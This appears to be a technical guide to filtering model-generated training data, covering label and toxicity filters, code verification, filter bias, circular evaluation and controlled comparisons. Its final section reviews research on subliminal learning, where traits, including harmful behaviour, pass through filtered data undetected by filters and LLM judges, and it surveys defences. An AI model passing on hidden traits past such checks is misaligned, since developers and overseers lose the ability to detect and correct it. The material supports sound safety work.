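The label filter in the earlier example keeps 90% of correctly labelled messages and 30% of mislabelled ones, so its *B* is 0.75. For the judge that shares the generator's mistakes, *B* is 0.56, and with no filter it is 0.5. The generator mislabels 15% of the workplace messages, so in theory even the unfiltered data would work if there were enough of it. But the mistakes may be concentrated in one kind of message. If the generator mislabels 60% of sarcastic messages, 33% of the sarcastic messages that pass the label filter are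 mislabelled, compared with 54% of those that pass the judge. A classifier trained on the messages the judge keeps would probably misclassify sarcastic messages, however many it was trained on.

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a maths task in which a program can check every answer. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which describe how a matrix stretches space. The model then generated answers for up to 10 million new matrices. Answers within 1% of the true values counted as correct. New models trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, despite training on 50 times as many examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. An imperfect filter also helped, and with 10 million examples the new model did better than the generator once *B* exceeded about 0.65. A filter that keeps every correct answer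 reaches that value if it rejects about 46% of the wrong ones.

The generator ranked its own answers poorly. When it generated 50 answers for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but the answer to which it gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, slightly fewer than when it generated a single answer. This is probably because the ranking used the same probabilities that had produced the mistakes, so a mistake with a high probability was ranked first.

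The generator did better at selecting news summaries. The researchers trained the generator, Llama 2 7B, on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A new model trained on the summaries to which the generator gave the highest probability did better than the generator. Selection by Llama 3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as random selection. The best results came from keeping the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on an eighth of the generated summaries, selected this way, scored higher than one trained on all the professional summaries, but the test also measured word overlap, which favours this method.

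Self-selection may have worked because the task was different. In the maths task, the generator had to pick the right answer from several for the same matrix. In the news task, it chose which pairs of article and summary to keep, and it favoured pairs that were easy to learn from. It also had access to many articles that it had not trained on. The researchers suggest that Llama 3 did poorly because its judgements were less closely related to Llama 2's output, so a model that writes better does not always filter better. *B* predicted which selection method would work best, so a developer can estimate φ and ψ from a labelled sample before paying for any training.

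### Selecting the least toxic text

Filtering can also change how a model writes. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) took about 51,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a fifth of them toxic. In one version, five models each completed every opening. In another, Llama 2 7B completed each opening ten times. The researchers scored the completions with Perspective and kept the least toxic one for each opening. They then trained Llama 2 7B and the larger Mixtral on the selected texts.

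To test the result, they had each trained model write 25 continuations for each of 300 highly toxic openings. The table shows the expected maximum toxicity, which is the average score of the worst continuation for each opening, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Trained model | Source of the training texts | Before training | Random selection | Least toxic selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | One model | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
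| Mixtral | One model | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral | Five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Selection lowered the score by 21 to 29 points compared with the original model and by 17 to 30 points compared with random selection. The randomly selected sets had the same number of texts, so dataset size can't explain the difference. Llama 2's average score on seven reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, while Mixtral's fell from 70.2% to 68.7% with five source models and to 67.5% with one.

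Some of the improvement may come from refusals. In one published example, the original model continued an angry rant about politics, while the trained model wrote that it could not provide profanity or insults. Perspective gave the refusal a toxicity score of only 0.11. A developer who selects texts by toxicity score should remove refusals first, or the new model may learn to refuse.

### When a strict filter hurts

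In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found that a stricter filter can produce a worse model. The open model DeepSeek-V3 wrote programming problems, solutions and tests, and the researchers trained Cohere's Command 7B on the solutions that passed the tests. Every training set had 70,000 generated examples, so only the selection changed.

Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the share of benchmark problems the model solved on its first attempt by 3 percentage points. Requiring three or four tests lowered that share again. The additional tests had removed mostly hard problems, which turned out to be valuable. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on the reverse proportions.

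Requiring solutions to pass only 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On a difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% improved the score by 1 point when the tests were thorough but reduced it by 0.5 points when they were basic.

A filter can select only the good solutions it can recognise, a limit that Gureja and colleagues call the verification ceiling. They had programming experts review 300 examples. Only 21% of the generated tests were both correct and complete, and 49% of the solutions that failed the generated tests passed tests written by junior experts.

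The correctness of the solutions still mattered. The researchers trained models on two sets of solutions to 41,000 problems. Solutions in one set passed 85% of their tests on average, and those in the other passed 5%. The model trained on the mostly correct solutions had a solve rate 3 points higher.

Filtering probably removes hard examples from prose too, because label filters also favour typical texts over unusual ones. The ceiling set by the judge's ability should also apply to prose, because a judge that misunderstands sarcasm will reject correctly labelled sarcastic messages.

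The thresholds used to filter programs don't carry over to labels. A program that passes 70% of its tests can be mostly right and still worth learning from, but a label is either right or wrong, whatever its score. Developers also can't test a message for hostility the way they can test a program.

Some evidence from prose comes from preference data, in which each example records which of two responses is better. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) tested two filtering methods, removing between 10% and 40% of such data. The trained models were best when the filter removed 20% to 30%, about the share of errors in well-known datasets of this kind. A developer whose generator mislabels 5% of its texts would probably do better to remove less.

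### Filtering generated hate speech

The results are less encouraging when the filter is a classifier trained on the data the developer wants to extend. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (*LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, 2024) tested such a filter on four datasets of English hate speech, one of toxic German comments and one of patronising language. For each dataset, they trained one version of GPT-3 Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, on the toxic texts and another on the harmless ones. Each version generated at least 40,000 texts. The best classifier trained on the original data then discarded every text whose predicted label didn't match the intended one or whose score was below 0.7.

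The filter removed far more toxic texts than harmless ones. In the worst case, it kept 41,790 of 43,479 harmless texts but only 1,521 of 42,540 toxic ones. The generated data started with roughly equal numbers of each and ended with about 27 harmless texts for every toxic one.

Adding the filtered texts didn't improve the best results on any of the hate-speech datasets. On the most imbalanced dataset, the F1 score of HateBERT, a classifier already adapted to abusive language, fell from 92.6% to 84.2%. It fell only to 89.6% when the researchers used the generated texts just to balance the two classes. For patronising language, the same balancing raised F1 from 71.5% to 73.7%, the best result on that dataset, but the researchers did not test whether the gain was statistically significant.

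Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that GPT-3's safeguards prevented it from writing convincing hate speech but allowed patronising remarks. The filter may also be responsible, because it favours texts that resemble the original data. The results can't separate the two explanations, because no classifier was trained on the unfiltered texts.

### Is it better to keep some toxic text?

Removing toxic material from web training data can make a model worse at predicting harmless text too. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared models with 1.4 billion parameters trained with and without toxicity filtering. The strictest filter raised the loss on text with low toxicity scores from 2.30 to 2.47, and on text with high scores from 2.62 to 3.52. Some of the second increase is intended, but high-scoring text also includes harmless text that the detector wrongly scores as toxic.

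*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models became disproportionately worse at predicting African-American English and text that mentions minorities. Crowdworkers also judged that the models wrote worse continuations of African-American English. The study attributes this to bias in the data used to train toxicity classifiers.

More recent audits have found similar bias in what filters remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested filtering methods collected from 55 technical reports. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Qwen3Guard labeled 68.3% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people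 unsafe or controversial, compared with 43.6% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

Two annotators also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be lower. These audits measured what the filters removed, but not how removing it affected a trained model.

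Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model can be easier to detoxify if it has seen toxic text. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so a rare concept shares its direction with unrelated ones, and suppressing the rare concept disturbs the others too. In an experiment with a tiny model, this overlap shrank as a rare pattern became more common in the training data.

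They then trained models with about a billion parameters on filtered web text, with or without text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. After training, they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Another was DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100:

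| Treatment after training | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% from 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

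Before treatment, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering hardly affected its ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering lowered its toxicity on ToxiGen to 2.6 but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Steering became less effective again when more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

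The experiment has two weaknesses. Li, Chen and colleagues added the toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text, so the model in the table trained on about a tenth more text than the model trained only on clean text. Training a third model with the same amount of extra clean text instead would have shown whether the additional text mattered. The models were also very small by current standards.

Two papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether filtering helps. *Detoxification for LLM* reports that detoxifying the training text made models much less toxic, with a negligible effect on other tasks. The detoxified models wrote slightly worse text, and the paper warns that stricter cleaning can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding generated documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussions of badly behaved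 ones.

The answer may also depend on what the filter removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes specialist knowledge, such as medicine, by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Models trained on the filtered data were easier to teach to refuse questions about the missing subject. The paper suggests that this is because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. To recognise toxicity, a model has to detect abusive uses of familiar words.

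A possible compromise, used in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), is to let the model read toxic passages without training it to produce them.

The workplace classifier does not generate text, so it cannot repeat an insult. But if real colleagues sometimes insult each other, a classifier trained without insults may mislabel their messages. The developer could therefore keep some insulting messages if their sentiment labels are correct. Filtering out the insults would make more sense for a chatbot trained on the same messages, because it might repeat them.

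### When the filter also grades the model

An evaluation is circular if the same detector filters the training data and then grades the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe how researchers labeled data with Perspective's scores, trained models on the labels, and then judged those models with Perspective or a benchmark based on it. They found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, in addition to those that used it for filtering.

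Circular evaluation hides the filter's blind spots. Suppose a model writes 1,000 messages, of which 100 contain open insults and another 100 are hostile without rude words. A detector catches 90% of the open insults and 25% of the others. The developer uses it to filter the training data and trains a new model:

| | Original model | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 100 | 10 | 90% |
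| Hostile without rude words | 100 | 100 | None |
| All hostile messages | 200 | 110 | 45% |
| Messages the detector flags | 115 | 34 | 70% |

The reduction measured with the detector is 70%, but the real reduction is 45%. False rejections can also make the new model appear less toxic. If the detector flags harmless messages about gay colleagues, filtering removes them and the new model writes about gay people less often. Its toxicity score then improves even though there was no hostility to remove.

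*LLM See, LLM Do* has this problem because it used Perspective both to select the training texts and to grade the models. Its results show that selection can strongly reduce Perspective scores, but people might notice a smaller reduction in hostility. The 4chan experiment also used Perspective to grade the models, but not to select their training data, so the problem is less serious there.

Grading a model's output with a different detector from the one that filtered its training data helps only if the two detectors make different mistakes. It is safer to have people rate a random sample of each model's output without knowing which model wrote it. The same problem arises with classifiers. If the label filter mistakes sarcasm for praise, a test labelled by that filter will count the same mistake by the new classifier as correct.

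### A fair comparison

A developer who wants to know whether filtering helped needs at least three training sets. Suppose that the five filters keep 7,150 of the 10,000 workplace messages, as in the earlier example:

| Training set | Messages |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All 10,000 |
| Filtered | The 7,150 that passed |
| Randomly reduced | 7,150 drawn at random from the 10,000 |

The filtered and random sets are the same size, so comparing models trained on them shows whether the filters selected better messages. Comparing the filtered set with the unfiltered one shows whether better selection made up for the lost data. If the filtered set gives better results than the random one but not the unfiltered one, the filters select well but remove too much, and the developer should generate more messages or lower the thresholds.

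*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes a random control of this kind in its test of filters meant to remove training examples that make a model misbehave. In one comparison, its measure of misbehaviour rose by 0.13 after training on all the data, by 0.12 after training on data filtered by a classifier, and by 0.21 after training on a random half of the data. The classifier seems to help very little compared with no filtering, but much more compared with the random half. The comparison would be more precise if the random set had exactly as many examples as the filtered one.

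Filters can also change the proportions of groups and labels, as the hate-speech filter did. To test whether this matters, the developer can draw a second random set from the unfiltered messages, matching the filtered set's number of messages for each combination of group and sentiment. If a model trained on this set does as well as one trained on the filtered set, the improvement came from the proportions.

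The amount of training can also affect whether filtering helps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a large pool of web text with filtered versions, some of which kept only 28.2% or 13% of it. The unfiltered pool gave better results than every filtered version, but only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Generated data may behave differently, because a developer can replace what the filters remove. A developer should still train each model for the same number of steps and test the model size that will be used.

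The test messages should be real messages that people wrote and labelled, and they should not be filtered. Filtering would remove the kinds of message that the filters tend to reject, so a classifier that can't handle them would seem better than it is. If the label filter was trained on real labelled messages, all the training sets should include those messages. Otherwise, only the filtered set would benefit from the human labels, through the filter.

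Many gains from filtering are small. For text, conformal filtering added at most 3 points over using no generated data, and distance filtering added 1.75 points. Differences of this size can easily be due to chance, so the developer should train several classifiers on each set with different random seeds, and draw a new random set each time.

The size of the test also matters. Suppose two classifiers, one of them trained on the filtered set, label the same 1,000 real messages. The one trained on the filtered set is right on 50 messages that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 30 that the other gets right, so it leads by 2 percentage points. If the classifiers were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. With a split of 45 to 35, the lead would be 1 point, and a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time.

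Overall accuracy can also improve even if the classifier gets worse on messages about one group. If 100 of the 1,000 test messages are about Polish colleagues, accuracy on those could fall by 10 points while overall accuracy rises by 2. The developer therefore needs enough test messages about each group to compare the classifiers group by group, especially for groups whose messages the filters removed most often.

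## Can data that pass every filter still transmit an unwanted trait?

Data that pass every filter can still transmit an unwanted trait, especially when the model trained on them is closely related to the model that generated them. In subliminal learning, a language model with a certain trait writes texts that have nothing to do with the trait, and a second model (the student) acquires the trait by training on them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

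### The owl experiment

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it to love owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with other models, gives a typical request: continue 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with up to ten more values of at most three digits. A format filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested form. The researchers then trained the student, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the remaining lists without the system prompt.

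According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students then named the generator's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on the output of a generator with no favourite. Training on numbers alone therefore can't explain the preference. The effect also appeared when the generator wrote code.

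Researchers discovered the effect by accident, co-author Anna Sztyber-Betley recalls in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*. A chatbot trained to write flawed code had started to behave like an internet troll, and when asked for random numbers it kept producing 666 and 420. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations and trained a student model on the rest, but it still gave harmful answers. Sztyber-Betley stresses that the effect is weak and that not every paragraph of AI-generated text hides a message.

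Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that none of the methods in the original study, including LLM judges, could identify the trait from the data, so the judges did no better than the format filter.

### Why the base model matters

In the original study, transfer occurred mainly when the generator and the student started from the same base model weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 did not acquire the love of owls.

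Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one small enough training step on any text the generator writes moves the student's weights towards the generator's, whatever the text is about.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the generator's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. For an input *x*, let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the output. The generator's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, it moves the student's weights by a small multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this step that points towards the generator is proportional to

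Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is a squared length and so can't be negative. This holds even if *x* is a request for numbers and Δ came from training on texts about owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, and the step can lead away from the generator.

The theorem covers only one small training step, and a student can move closer to the generator without behaving noticeably differently. It also applies only to a generator that acquired its trait through training, so it doesn't cover the owl-loving GPT-4.1, which had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt.

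### What carries the trait?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers prompted generators. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in much the same direction on every input, and training on the output teaches the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the generator while it wrote numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. In tests of 16 animals, the preference also failed to transfer for the four whose direction couldn't change the model's own preference.

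Other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Hadley and Gultepe found such a shift in students only when they had biased the generator by adding the direction to its activations. Students of generators biased with a prompt acquired the preference without the shift.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills can transfer too, not just preferences. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and removed texts with words related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A second version of the experiment raised accuracy to 59.8%, compared with 48.8% for the best single direction the researchers could find. They also found that harmful behaviour can transfer, which someone could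 exploit.

Researchers also disagree about whether the numbers are related to the trait. Sztyber-Betley notes that the owl-loving model often wrote 121, the number of the snowy owl plate in *Birds of America*. But if such associations were the main cause, a student with a different base model should learn them too. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights that the generator and student shared. Noise should obscure associations learned from text, but it made transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They conclude that accidental connections in the shared weights play a key role.

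### Transfer between different models

A shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from generators that differed from them in several ways. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models, and the starting weights here are the random values from which pretraining begins. The table shows how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, and the median gain among those students:

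| Generator and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |
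| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |

Although the median was low, one Pythia student gained 61.1 points from a generator with different starting weights and data order. However, these models had at most about a billion parameters, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

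Blank and colleagues had treated the lack of transfer between models as a fact to explain, but Feng, Springer and colleagues found weak transfer. They also discuss experiments in which preferences passed between model families when the generator answered ordinary questions instead of writing numbers. The filtered texts still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and LLM judges could often identify. In the workplace data, such a trace might be slightly less enthusiastic praise for one group. A better filter could catch some of these traces.

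### Why checking each text is not enough

Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone could transmit a preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased generator's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Training on the new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier studies of larger models, shuffling the numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers or their connection to the prompt probably matters more in those models.

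Suppose an unbiased generator starts 1% of its number lists with 121, and a generator with a preference for owls starts 2% with it. A filter has no reason to reject any particular list that starts with 121. But in 10,000 lists, 121 would come first about 200 times instead of 100, and chance would usually change the count by only about 10. The developer could detect the difference by comparing the lists with those of an unbiased generator, but still wouldn't know that it was related to owls.

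Stereotypes that appear only in dataset counts are easier to find, because the developer can guess which characteristics to compare. A more accurate judge wouldn't solve the problem, since each text is acceptable on its own. Cloud and colleagues, quoted in Futurism's *Devil in the Details*, write that "filtering may be insufficient to prevent this transmission, even in principle".

Selecting training data can create a preference even when the data's generator is unbiased. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals by excluding certain numbers from training on purely random lists. They chose which numbers to exclude by estimating the numbers' effect on the preference, which an ordinary filter doesn't do.

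### The same data can have different effects

The training method also affects whether the student acquires the trait. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. The rank of these matrices determines how many directions the update can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

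Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) for every rank. With the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a generator with a preference for cats, a student with rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced strong transfer. So a small trial run could seem safe even if the full dataset would transmit the trait.

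Whether the trait appears can also depend on the system prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. Results for the same family of models can conflict. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe report almost 100% preference for the target animal in the 8-billion-parameter version.

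### What developers can do

The best-supported precaution is to use a student whose base model differs from the generator's. The workplace classifier would meet this condition if it were built on BERT and a GPT model wrote the messages. The risk is greatest when a model trains on its own output, as GPT-3 did in *Self-Instruct*.

If the generator and the student must share a base model, the developer should choose a generator whose behaviour is well understood. The developer should test its preferences and also find out how it was trained, because equally biased generators can differ in how much bias they transmit. In some experiments, Tang and colleagues trained generators on documents that made them prefer bears, then trained students on the generators' word probabilities. Moving the statements about bears from the end of the documents to the start substantially reduced transfer, although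 the generators remained about as biased.

Cloud and colleagues, quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, recommend examining where models and training data came from. For each text, the developer could record the generator, its version and the full system prompt. The evidence for keeping such records is indirect, but without them nobody can tell whether a student model shares the generator's base model or whether the generator had an unusual prompt.

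Changing the training method may reduce transmission. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised students for making different predictions from the base model, mainly early in training. When students learned from a biased generator's solutions to maths problems, their probability of naming the generator's favourite animal rose by 0.85 points on average with the penalty, compared with 3.32 without it. Their maths accuracy improved almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0). Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers were less reliable.

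Feng, Springer and colleagues found, by contrast, that penalizing changes to the weights made transfer stronger. Penalizing changed predictions also made it stronger in a different kind of training. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a penalty will help before testing the student.

That test needs a control student trained on similar data from an unbiased generator, and it should use the system prompts that the student will have in training and in use. It should also include open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, because direct questions can miss a trait. In experiments by Feng, Springer and colleagues, many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the generator's favourite in everyday answers.

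Someone still has to think of the trait before testing for it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, avoid this by searching for the system prompt that makes the whole dataset most probable. In theory, the best match is the prompt that the generator had. Their method recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while earlier methods did so in at most 7. It sometimes found the trait in data from which the student had not learned it, so a positive result justifies testing the student but doesn't prove that it has the trait.

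Egan and colleagues look for unknown traits in the student's weights. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one generator, each for a different task. Any trait the generator passes on should change the weights in a similar way each time, while the effects of the tasks vary. The method finds the most consistent change, which the developer can amplify until the model mentions the trait in answers to unrelated questions. In tests on animal preferences, removing this change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. The method always returns a change, even if there is no trait, and it can miss a trait that affects the datasets unevenly.
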